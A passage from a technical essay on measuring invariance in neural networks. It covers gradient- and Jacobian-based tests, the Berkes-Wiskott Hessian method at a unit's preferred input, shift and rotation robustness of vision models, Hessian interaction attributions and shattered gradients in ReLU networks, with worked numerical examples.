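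Suppose a layer has two units, f = x1² + x2² and x3. At (3, 4, 7), the rows of J are (6, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 100 for the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), 1 for (0, 0, 1) and 0 for (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The last is the tangent direction of the rotation, which we could not find using M. However, replacing f with h would give the same J, so the result does not show whether the invariance holds for more than an infinitesimal rotation.

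In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues tested whether people share these sensitivities. If people perceived an image through the layer's responses plus a fixed amount of random noise, their threshold for noticing a change along an eigenvector would be proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 would become visible at a tenth of the strength needed along one with eigenvalue 1. The matrix JᵀJ for a photograph is too large to store, so the researchers found the extreme eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying random noise by the matrix.

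They did this for six photographs and six layers of VGG16. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a distortion and chose the more distorted version. The detection threshold was the distortion strength at which they were right 75% of the time. If a layer resembles human vision, the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable should have a much higher threshold than the one it predicts to be most noticeable. The ratio of the two thresholds was larger for the early layers than for the deeper ones. People found the deeper layers' "most noticeable" distortions easier to see, but in general they also found the "least noticeable" ones easier to see.

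The deeper layers therefore had local invariances that people do not share. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training might have made the network too invariant, or that the architecture might be responsible. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so it must be insensitive to some directions whatever its weights are. The sample was small, and they tested only the two extreme directions for each photograph and layer.

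The method exposed a difference between two models that did not show up in an ordinary test. The researchers trained a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters and a 12-parameter model of early vision to predict how people rate distorted images. On new images from the same collection, the network's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.86 and the small model's at 0.82. But when 19 people viewed the extreme distortions, the small model predicted their sensitivity far better than the network did.

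### Applying the transformation itself

A test that applies the transformation itself needs no derivatives. Goodfellow and colleagues' invariance score, for example, divides a unit's firing rate for transformed versions of its strongest inputs by its firing rate for random inputs. They calculated it on artificial stripes, whose phase they could vary through a full cycle, and on natural videos filmed at 60 frames per second. For each video frame that strongly excited a unit, they tested the same patch up to five frames earlier and later. The videos let them include rotation in depth, whose tangent direction can't be computed from a single photograph because the rotation brings new parts of an object into view.

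They measured a network with built-in pooling, called a convolutional deep belief network, at two depths:

| Transformation | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 | 38.2% |
| Orientation of stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 | 48.7% |
| Shift in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 | 51.0% |
| Rotation in depth in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 | 79.5% |

If 1% of random inputs make the units fire, a score of 95.3 means they still fire for 95.3% of the shifted stripes. In the video with rotation in depth, even the second layer's units still fired for only about 19% of the nearby frames. In the autoencoders without pooling, deeper layers were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation, both in the plane of the picture and in depth.

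The score depends on a threshold, so it misses gradual changes. If a unit's threshold is 2, a fall in its response from 10 to 3 counts as perfect invariance, whereas a tangent test would detect the fall.

Zeiler and Fergus avoided a threshold by plotting the distance between the feature vectors of the original and transformed images against the size of the transformation. The curve's initial slope is the length of Jt, so the plot extends the tangent test to larger transformations. In layer 7, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the size of a shift or a change of scale, so the initial slope would have been a fair guide to the rest of the curve. This is encouraging for derivative-based tests, but it comes from five images and one network.

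In *Learned Deformation Stability in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested a much wider class of transformations. They placed a grid of 25 points on each ImageNet image, moved each point by a random amount of up to 10 pixels in each direction, and warped the image smoothly to fit. To make layers easier to compare, they divided the change in each layer's activations by the typical distance between its activations for two unrelated images. Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable than networks without it. After training, the difference had almost disappeared, and the early layers had often become more sensitive. They attributed stability largely to smoother filters, which networks learned with or without pooling.

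### Shifts of a single pixel

These results suggest that deeper layers are more invariant, but experiments with very small shifts found the reverse. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* reports that a one-pixel change could alter the predicted class for up to 30% of images when the researchers shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background. When they shifted an ordinary crop instead, the figure was between 5% and 14%. In classifiers trained on the features of individual layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

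The two findings are compatible. In an early layer, a shift moves activity from one unit to its neighbour, so each unit changes considerably, but a classifier that adds up neighbouring units can get nearly the same total. Deeper layers keep fewer positions, so a feature that falls between them may disappear from the total.

Blurring before downsampling helps, but a nonlinearity can undo the benefit. In an example from the same paper, blurring a single bright pixel and then sampling every second position gives (0, 4, 4, 0), or (1, 6, 1, 0) if the pixel is first shifted by one position. Both add up to 8, but if the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

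The networks were also much more stable under shifts for photographs that resembled their training images, such as centred close-ups of dogs, than for unusual ones. They seem to have learned invariance to shifts of familiar pictures rather than to shifts in general, which agrees with the larger errors that Gruver and colleagues found on unfamiliar data.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on newer networks by moving the crop within a slightly larger photograph, so that one row or column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. They recorded whether the predicted class stayed the same, and whether the most similar image in a set of 1,300 images from the same class stayed the same. The second test examines the network's internal representation. The table gives the percentage of images for which each result stayed the same, first for a random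 shift and then for the most damaging one. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to shifts in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other.

| Network | Accuracy | Same class, random | Same class, worst | Same nearest image, random | Same nearest image, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
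| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

The first three rows fit the trend that more accurate networks are more invariant. AFC was the steadiest of the four but the least accurate, so architecture can matter more than the Lie derivative comparison of blur and training recipes might suggest. The nearest-image test is strict, because when two images are almost equally similar, a tiny change can switch which one counts as nearest.

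Random shifts of one pixel changed DINOv2's predicted class in 2.4% of cases, and shifts of nine pixels changed it in only 4.1%. If the class scores drifted steadily as the image moved, the larger shift should have changed many more classes. The scores probably fluctuate over short distances, as the edge detector's response does. In that case, a derivative at one image would exaggerate the effect of a longer shift.

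*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares how often models keep their predictions after whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, with pixels that leave one edge of the image re-entering at the opposite edge. The standard XCiT-Small vision transformer kept its prediction for 91.4% of images after whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% after half-pixel shifts. A variant built to handle whole-pixel shifts kept 100% of its predictions after whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% after half-pixel shifts. The alias-free version scored 99.5% and 99.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

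### Rotation and recent vision models

Current encoders tolerate shifts better than rotations. *What DINO saw* (2026) applies the construction behind the Lie derivative with full-size transformations instead of infinitesimal ones. It transforms an image, extracts DINOv2's features, undoes the transformation on the features and uses them to label each part of the image. The overlap with the correct labels was 0.762 for untouched images and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped pixels around to the opposite side, but it fell to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. The stability under shifts may be consistent with the finding that a one-pixel shift changed 15% of nearest images, because a dataset average can stay the same while individual results change in both directions. The wrapped shift also brought no new pixels into the image.

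Invariance to rotation depends on the size of the angle. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of rotated and unrotated letters in four encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then diverged, most steeply for DINOv2. A tangent test at the upright letter would measure only the effect of very small rotations. For letters from less common scripts, similarity did not fall steadily as the angle increased, so a measurement at 30 degrees would be a poor guide to one at 60.

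A model can still answer wrongly when its encoder produces similar features for an image and its rotated copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder was among the more stable at large rotation angles, but when Qiu and colleagues asked the full model whether one handwritten character was a rotated copy of another, it recognised only 2% of the true copies.

A model's answers can also change when its features barely move. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that shifting an image moved one vision-language model's internal representation by 0.033 and rotating it by 0.057, compared with 0.314 for a control. Some answers still differed, and for several kinds of change a model with 8 billion parameters was no more stable than one with 2 billion. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) also found that shifts of a few pixels often changed the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini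 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. These results conflict with the trend among the 410 classifiers, where larger models were more invariant. But the measurements differ, because an answer also depends on the language model that interprets the image features, and it can flip after a very small change if two answers are almost equally likely.

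## Curvature around a unit's preferred input

Berkes and Wiskott developed a way to find a unit's invariances without choosing a transformation in advance. Their method starts at the unit's preferred input and finds the directions in which the response falls most slowly. These invariances are usually approximate, because the response falls at least slightly in every direction from an isolated maximum. At the preferred input, the gradient has no component along the sphere of equal-norm images, so it can't be used to rank the directions, but the second derivatives usually can.

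The Hessian's eigenvectors are less useful at images that do not maximize the unit's response, where the response tends to curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If the second derivatives along two eigenvectors are 2 and −2, the second derivative in the direction halfway between them is zero. Berkes and Wiskott calculate that with N input values, there can be an (N − 3)-dimensional surface on which the first and second derivatives are both zero. At a maximum, the response does not curve upwards in any direction, so the directions can be put in a meaningful order.

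### From the preferred input to a ranked list of directions

The Hessian H has one entry for every pair of pixels, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which describes how the derivative for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. It adds a third term to the Taylor expansion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a direction w of length 1, wᵀHw is the second derivative of the response along a straight line in that direction. Berkes and Wiskott worked out the method for quadratic functions, and *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a companion to the Stanford project page, extends it to other activation functions. It has four steps:

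1. Find the preferred input x⁺ among all images of a fixed norm.
2. Compute H at x⁺ and restrict it to the *tangent plane*, which contains all directions at right angles to x⁺. To do this, choose N − 1 perpendicular directions in the plane, make them the columns of a matrix B, and calculate BᵀHB.
3. Find the eigenvectors of BᵀHB and multiply them by B to turn them back into image changes. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the most invariant direction, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue gives the least invariant.
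4. Starting at x⁺, move across the sphere in each of these directions and record the images as a video. Stop when the response falls below a set fraction of its maximum, or after 90 degrees.

Finding the preferred input is easier for quadratic functions than for most others. If the response is ½xᵀHx + b · x plus a constant, the preferred input satisfies Hx + b = λx for some number λ. Berkes and Wiskott show that λ lies in a known interval and that the norm of x decreases steadily as λ grows, so a one-dimensional search over λ finds the preferred input. Other functions generally require a numerical search, which can stop at a lower peak.

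The preferred input also depends on the chosen norm. The linear weights b largely determine it when the norm is small, but it approaches the first eigenvector of H as the norm grows. Berkes and Wiskott usually used the average norm of the training images, so that the preferred input would be comparable to a typical training image.

### Why the largest eigenvalue gives the most invariant direction

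A straight step in the tangent plane would leave the sphere, so the method follows a *great circle*, the straightest possible path on its surface. On a sphere of radius 1, the great circle from x⁺ in the direction w is

φ(t) = cos t · x⁺ + sin t · w

It starts at x⁺ when t = 0 and reaches w after 90 degrees. Differentiating once gives φ′(t) = −sin t · x⁺ + cos t · w. Differentiating again gives φ″(t) = −φ(t), because the path constantly bends towards the centre of the sphere. Applying the chain rule twice to the response along this path gives

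d²f(φ(t))/dt² = φ′(t)ᵀ H φ′(t) + ∇f(φ(t)) · φ″(t)

At the start of the path, φ′ is w and φ″ is −x⁺, so the second derivative is

wᵀHw − ∇f(x⁺) · x⁺

The first term is the curvature of the response along a straight line, and the second comes from the bend in the path. The gradient at x⁺ normally points outwards, so an inward bend reduces the response. On a sphere of radius r, with distance measured along its surface, this second term is divided by r².

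The first derivative at x⁺ is zero along every great circle, so for small t the response changes by about ½t² times the second derivative. At a maximum the second derivative cannot be positive, so the response falls most slowly in the direction where the second derivative is closest to zero. The term ∇f(x⁺) · x⁺ is the same for every direction, so wᵀHw is largest in that direction too. Within the tangent plane, the eigenvector of BᵀHB with the largest eigenvalue gives this direction. Each later eigenvector gives the slowest fall among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

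### Two small examples

Let a unit's response be f(x) = ½xᵀHx = 3x1² + 2.95x2² + 0.5x3², where H is a diagonal matrix with entries 6, 5.9 and 1. On the sphere of radius 1, the response has a maximum of 3 at x⁺ = (1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (6, 0, 0), so ∇f(x⁺) · x⁺ = 6. A saliency map at x⁺ would highlight x1 and show zeros for x2 and x3.

The second derivative is 5.9 − 6 = −0.1 towards x2 and 1 − 6 = −5 towards x3. Along the first great circle, the response is 3 − 0.05 sin²t. After 90 degrees, the input has changed from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), but the response is still 2.95, or 98.3% of the maximum. Along the second circle, the response is 3 − 2.5 sin²t, which falls to 80% of the maximum after about 29 degrees and to 17% after 90.

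The method also distinguishes x1² + x2² from 6x1 + 8x2, which have the same gradient at (3, 4, 0). Both units have a maximum there on a sphere of radius 5, so they can share a preferred input x⁺. For both, ∇f(x⁺) · x⁺ / r² = 50/25 = 2. Moving from x⁺ in the direction w = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) begins a rotation of the pair (x1, x2). For the quadratic unit, wᵀHw is 2, so the second derivative along the sphere is 2 − 2 = 0, which reflects the unit's invariance to this rotation. The linear unit has zero Hessian, so its second derivative is 0 − 2 = −2.

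However, the quadratic unit's second derivative towards x3 is also −2, although the unit's output doesn't depend on x3. On a sphere, x3 can grow only if x1 or x2 shrinks, which lowers the response. The method therefore doesn't list ignored inputs among the best invariances. It finds changes that can replace part of the preferred input without weakening the response. An ignored pattern can be added without changing the response, but replacing part of the preferred input with it weakens the response.

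### Quadratic units learned from natural images

Berkes and Wiskott tested the method on functions that resembled complex cells. They shifted, rotated and zoomed a window over natural photographs and rescaled each view to 16 by 16 pixels. They reduced the 256 pixel values to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. From these numbers they learned quadratic functions with *slow feature analysis*, which finds functions whose outputs change as slowly as possible over time without staying constant. Because the views changed as the window moved, training for slow outputs directly encouraged invariance to those movements.

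Almost all the preferred inputs were Gabor patches. One unit had Hessian eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54 for two patches whose stripes were a quarter of a cycle apart. Moving from one patch to the other should therefore reduce the response very little, much like moving in the first direction in the example above. This unit, also described in the first section, kept 99.6% of its response when the input moved 90 degrees in this direction, but fell below 80% after 55 degrees in a direction that changed the stripes' orientation. A linear unit with no constant term would fall to 80% after 37 degrees in every direction.

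Other videos showed units tolerating changes in the position, size, spacing, orientation or curvature of the stripes. In these published examples, the units kept 80% to 92% of their response after walks of 29 to 59 degrees. Berkes and Wiskott applied the same analysis to the inputs that suppressed each unit most. Those were usually Gabor patches too, which suggests that inhibition was important to what the units had learned.

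An eigenvector can look meaningless when displayed as an image on its own. The one that produced the change in curvature had no obvious structure, but adding it to the preferred input visibly bent the stripes. Berkes and Wiskott therefore recommend looking at the transformed stimulus. Their example is a unit Hashimoto described in 2003, whose third eigenvector was a Gabor patch at a slightly different orientation from the first two. This may mean that the unit tolerated small rotations, although Hashimoto thought it made the unit hard to interpret.

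Every unit has a flattest direction, even if it has learned nothing, so Berkes and Wiskott compared their results with random quadratic functions. Each function was a random combination of the inputs and all products of pairs of inputs. They rescaled these terms so that any combination of a fixed length had the same mean and variance on the training data as the learned units. They then took the second derivative along one randomly chosen direction from each function, which gave 50,000 independent values. They counted a learned direction as significant if it was flatter than the 95% limit for the random ones.

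By this test, 28% of the learned invariances were significant, an average of about 14 of the 49 directions per unit. The phase-shift direction was significant in every unit, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three significant directions. This is convincing evidence that learning produced unusually flat directions. The evidence applies only to individual directions, though, because the eigenvalues of one function depend on each other and the test does not assess them jointly.

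A significant direction may not correspond to a single nameable transformation either. If two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is equally valid, so a video might combine a rotation with a change of size. Berkes and Wiskott describe the strongly exciting stimuli as a cone around the preferred input, wide in the invariant directions and narrow in the others. The shape of this cone is more informative than any one video. Their later paper, *Analysis and interpretation of quadratic models of receptive fields* (2007), sets out the analysis as a laboratory protocol.

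### Tiled convolutional networks

Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2010), in *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, used such visualisations to examine a network designed to learn more than shift invariance. In an ordinary convolutional network, neighbouring units share the same filter, so pooling over them mainly adds tolerance to shifts. A tiled network shares filters only between units k steps apart, and k = 1 gives an ordinary convolutional network. With a larger k, neighbouring units can learn different filters, so a pooling unit can combine, for example, a filter with a rotated version of it.

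The first layer squares the output of each filter, and the pooling layer adds up a group of these squares and takes the square root:

p(x) = √(Σₖ (wₖ · x)²)

With two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, this is the square root of the energy model's response. In the paper's experiments, each pooling unit combined a 3 by 3 block of filters. The network learned the filters from unlabelled images by making the pooled responses *sparse*, meaning that most are close to zero for any one image.

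The Stanford University project page shows results from a one-layer network with 16 maps, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Each unit received 10 by 10 pixels. The featured unit's preferred input looked like a Gabor patch, and videos of its five most invariant directions showed the patch shifting, rotating and changing size. In the least invariant direction, the edges of the patch turned in opposite ways, which suggests that the unit was highly sensitive to whether the edges were parallel. Units with random weights also sometimes had striped preferred inputs, but their videos often did not show one clear transformation.

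The comparison with random weights suggests that training produced the recognisable invariances. But the evidence is weaker than in the earlier study because it relies on judging videos by eye. The page describes the videos as representative of most units without counting how many units showed each invariance or testing its significance.

The videos are also a limited test of the extension to arbitrary networks, because the original method for quadratic functions would have found the same directions. Squaring p(x) gives an ordinary quadratic function, and taking the square root does not change which images produce equal responses or the order of the directions at the maximum. A network with several layers would be a harder test. The algorithm page describes how to compute the preferred input and the Hessian numerically for such networks, but the project page's examples come from the one-layer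 network.

The square root does affect how far each video runs. The Stanford researchers stopped when the response fell below 70% of its maximum, while Berkes and Wiskott stopped at 80%. A pooled response at 70% of its maximum is at 49% before the square root, since 0.7² = 0.49. In the first three-input example, the walk towards x3 ends after 29 degrees with the 80% rule. With the square root and the 70% rule, it ends after about 51 degrees, although the unit's level sets are the same. Angles from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

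### Computing second derivatives for larger inputs

For a unit that receives 10 by 10 pixels, the Hessian has 10,000 entries and is easy to compute. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion entries, which take up roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing it one column at a time also takes a number of backward passes proportional to the number of input values.

Finding a few invariant directions does not require the whole matrix. As Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, computing the product Hv for a chosen direction v takes about as long as computing a gradient. One can also approximate it from two gradients:

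Hv ≈ (∇f(x + εv) − ∇f(x − εv)) / 2ε

In the first example, with v = (0, 1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the gradients on either side of x⁺ are (6, 0.59, 0) and (6, −0.59, 0). Subtracting them and dividing by 0.2 gives (0, 5.9, 0), which is the second column of H.

Lanczos iteration uses repeated products of this kind to estimate the eigenvectors with the most extreme eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, used it to find which changes to an image generator's input alter the picture most. It could also find the flattest directions around a unit's preferred input if each step removed any component along x⁺. Ranking all 150,527 directions would still take a lot of computation and produce too many videos for a person to watch.

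### How the two methods compare

The gradient and the Hessian reveal different invariances partly because researchers compute them at different images:

| | Gradient | Hessian at the preferred input |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any image | The image of a fixed norm that excites the unit most |
| Result | One direction of fastest change | N − 1 directions, ranked by how slowly the response falls |
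| Cost | One forward and one backward pass | A search for the preferred input, then about N backward passes for the full matrix, or about one gradient's cost per product Hv |
| Invariances it finds | Small changes that someone specifies, and inputs that have no effect near the image | Changes that nobody specified in advance, such as a shift in the phase of stripes |
| Invariances it misses | Curved ones, such as rotating (x1, x2), unless someone supplies the tangent direction | Inputs the unit ignores, invariances around other images, and responses that dip and recover |

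A response that dips and recovers can reverse the Hessian's ranking. Suppose the response along one great circle is 0.9 + 0.1 cos 4t and along another is cos t. Both start at 1, but the first has a second derivative of −1.6 and the second only −1, so the method would rank the second as more invariant. Yet the first response never falls below 0.8, while the second reaches zero after 90 degrees. The response of a complex cell that pools a limited number of simple cells can ripple in this way as the phase changes. This problem does not arise for quadratic functions without the linear part b · x, because the second derivative at the maximum determines the response along the entire great circle. With a linear part, two directions can have the same second derivative but different responses farther from the maximum, so the ranking can still reverse. Berkes and Wiskott use the longer walks only for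 visualisation.

Wang and Ponce measured the shape of peaks without second derivatives, for units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They searched for the nearest and farthest images from the peak that lowered a unit's response to a given level. They produced the candidates with an image generator and measured distance with a metric designed to match human judgements of similarity. If the peak is approximately quadratic, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest is the square root of the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. In the first three-input example, curvatures of −5 and −0.1 would give a ratio of about 7.

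The ratio was large for units in the middle layers, so these units had both very flat and very steep directions. In the second-to-last layer, it averaged only 1.77 across 60 units, which means the curvatures differed by a factor of about three, and no direction stood out as especially invariant. The measurements cover only images the generator can produce, and measuring distances in pixel space could give different ratios.

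Adding second derivatives to an ordinary saliency map is another matter, and often changes little. Singla and colleagues used the Hessian of the classification loss with respect to the input, which measures how the error changes as the image changes. In a ReLU network, the class scores are linear in a small region around almost any image, so within that region all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax. With two classes and a probability P for the correct one, the Hessian of the loss is

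P(1 − P)(∇S₁ − ∇S₂)(∇S₁ − ∇S₂)ᵀ

With two classes, the loss curves only along ∇S₁ − ∇S₂, which is also the direction of its gradient. Singla and colleagues proved that this is approximately true with many classes when the network is confident. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their first- and second-order maps were nearly the same when a ResNet-50 was confident but could differ considerably when it was not.

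In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) later compared first-order and second-order maps on four networks and two datasets, using correctly classified images. They replaced the most highlighted pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. The two maps had the same score, to two decimal places, in all eight comparisons. On ImageNet photographs with a VGG network, the first-order map took 0.04 seconds per image and the second-order map took 2.44. These results are not evidence against the Hessian method for hidden units, because the curvature of a loss at an ordinary photograph differs from that of a unit at its preferred input.

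### Interactions between pixels

Most recent work on input Hessians uses their off-diagonal entries to find *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example 3x1x2. Its derivative with respect to x1 is 3x2, so raising x1 has a larger effect when x2 is large, and the off-diagonal entry is 3. A function that adds up separate contributions from each input has no interactions, so its off-diagonal entries are all zero.

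Interactions and invariances can occur separately. The unit x1² + x2² is invariant to rotating its two inputs, but the off-diagonal entries of its Hessian are zero. Interactions also depend on the coordinates used for the input. With u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2, the product x1x2 becomes ½(u² − v²), which has no interaction between u and v, although the function is the same. Rotating the coordinates this way does not change the invariant directions, because they come from the eigenvectors of the whole matrix, not from its individual entries.

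*Integrated Hessians* measures interactions over the path from a baseline to the input, instead of at one point. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, derived it by applying integrated gradients to their own output. This shows how much input j contributed to the importance of input i. For two different inputs and a baseline x′, the interaction is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

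Janizek and colleagues' main illustration is a network that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. The polynomial x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 has the same pattern of outputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs at (1, 1), just as it does at (0, 0). Integrated Hessians gives each input a value of 0.5 on its own and gives two interaction terms of −0.5, which shows that the inputs cancel each other. The output of their network was flat around all four combinations of inputs, so an ordinary Hessian at those points would have been zero and would not have shown the interaction.

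The method can also explain differences between language models. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", a transformer predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain each prediction but do not identify other sentences that would produce the same output.

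Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian to group pixels in photographs. They divide the image into regions with a separate segmentation model and start from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients value. They then add pixels whose Hessian entries with that pixel exceed a threshold, repeat the search from the added pixels, and stop at 2,000 pixels for ImageNet. They measure the importance of each of the five resulting groups using gradients along a path from the baseline.

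In the same pixel-replacement test, the groups scored higher than integrated gradients and four other methods in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For VGG on ImageNet, the groups scored 0.34 and integrated gradients scored 0.13, but the groups took 23.58 seconds per image instead of 0.13 seconds. The Hessian's contribution is less clear. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed the score in a test on MobileNet, whereas starting from random pixels lowered the scores of all the networks. The rule also selects only entries above a positive threshold, so it would miss a negative interaction like the one between two inputs that cancel.

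Both methods replace ReLU with a smooth function before taking second derivatives. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead leaves the network unchanged and averages its output over small random changes to the input. It then estimates the Hessian of this smoothed function from ordinary gradients. The full Hessian still has about 10 billion entries for a typical ImageNet photograph, so the paper suggests estimating only the leading eigenvectors, which would also be more useful for studying invariance.

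## Why gradients and curvature are harder to interpret in deeper layers

Zeiler and Fergus knew about the Hessian method but chose to compare each feature map's nine strongest activations. They accepted that the method gave some insight into invariances, but objected that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for a simple quadratic approximation to capture well. They did not test this claim, and later work supports only part of it. In a deep network, an approximation built from derivatives may hold only very close to the image, and in a ReLU network it has no quadratic part. Even where a quadratic fits well, it may not show any direction to be more invariant than the others.

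### Shattered gradients

A gradient is a useful guide to invariance only if it stays roughly the same when the image changes slightly. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that in deep networks with random weights it often doesn't. The experiment measured the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, in networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum of the weights of the active units. Moving along the input axis switches one unit on or off at a time, so the derivative changes in small steps, like a random walk, and neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input was almost no help in predicting the next.

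A network's derivative with respect to its input is a sum over all paths from input to output that run only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that two inputs both activate a quarter of them. A unit that is active for one input then has an even chance of being active for the other, so the correlation is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

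Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay because they provide a path around each ReLU that is open for every input. Each layer multiplies the variance of the derivative by 1 + 1 = 2 but the covariance between the derivatives at two inputs by only 1 + ½, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L, or 0.06 after ten layers. This decay is still exponential, but it slows to 1/√L if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of inputs. For 100 layers, the theory then predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is also scaled down to a tenth, whereas without skip connections the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero.

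For a hidden unit, L is the number of ReLU layers between the pixels and the unit, so gradients should change faster for units higher in the network. But the formulas apply to inputs that share no more active units than chance would give, which fits two unrelated photographs better than a photograph and a slightly shifted copy. If a fraction q of the units active for one image is also active for the other, the same counting gives a correlation of q^L between their gradients. With q = 0.95, the correlation is 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.08 after 50. With plain skip connections, the correlation is ((1 + q)/2)^L, or 0.28 after 50 layers for the same q.

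Gradient shattering also requires units that switch on for some inputs and off for others. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a 50-layer network without batch normalisation, deep units were active for either every input or none. Units that are always active act as linear units, and units that are never active output zero, so neither kind shatters the gradient.

### Do gradients still shatter after training?

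The theory applies to networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same effect of depth and skip connections in convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 photographs, but they expected shattering to decrease during training. How shattering affects training remained an open problem.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) tracked the derivative of a trained classifier's class score with respect to one pixel while moving from a photograph to a copy that looks identical to a person, and found that it fluctuated sharply. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) deliberately searched for small changes to an image that make its explanation map resemble a chosen target map while the network's output stays about the same. A network's output can therefore be nearly invariant to a change that alters the map. This complicates comparing an image's map with that of its transformed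 copy, because a mismatch may come from gradient fluctuations that barely affect the output.

The distance from an image to the nearest boundary between two linear pieces of the network is one measure of how far a gradient remains valid. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) tracked this distance over 20 passes through the training data of a two-class network. The average distance rose and then fell, so training did not steadily enlarge the region in which a gradient applies. There is still no general theory of how the pieces change during training, although *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that they hardly change in the special case of lazy training.

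Crossing a single boundary need not change the gradient much, because only the paths through the unit that switched are gained or lost. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman, 2017) overstates the change when it calls the gradients on the two sides unrelated. The paper discusses gradients with respect to the weights, but its argument also applies to gradients with respect to pixels. After many crossings, the gradient stops resembling the original, and a deep network can pack many crossings into a short distance.

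### ReLU networks have no curvature to measure

The Hessian has a more basic problem. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. On a sphere of radius 1, the second derivative of the response in a direction w, starting from the preferred input x⁺, was

wᵀHw − ∇f(x⁺) · x⁺

When H = 0, only the second term remains. It is the same for every w, so the method cannot rank the directions.

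Two directions can have the same second derivative at a preferred input even if the response differs greatly farther along them. Take the unit f = |x1| + |x2|, which ignores x3. A network can compute it with four ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x1 and x2 are the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, f is a piecewise-linear version of the complex cell. One of its preferred inputs on the unit sphere is (1, 1, 0)/√2, where the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the second derivative along the sphere is −√2 ≈ −1.41 in every direction. The table gives the response as a percentage of its maximum along two great circles through this input, one that changes the phase of the stripes and one that moves towards x3.

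| Angle from the preferred input | Changing the phase | Moving towards x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 87% | 87% |
| 45° | 71% | 71% |
| 60° | 87% | 50% |
| 90° | 100% | 0% |

The two responses are identical up to 45 degrees. At that angle the first walk reaches a kink, where x1 changes sign, and the response then rises back to its maximum. No derivative at the starting point can detect this difference, because it lies entirely in another linear piece.

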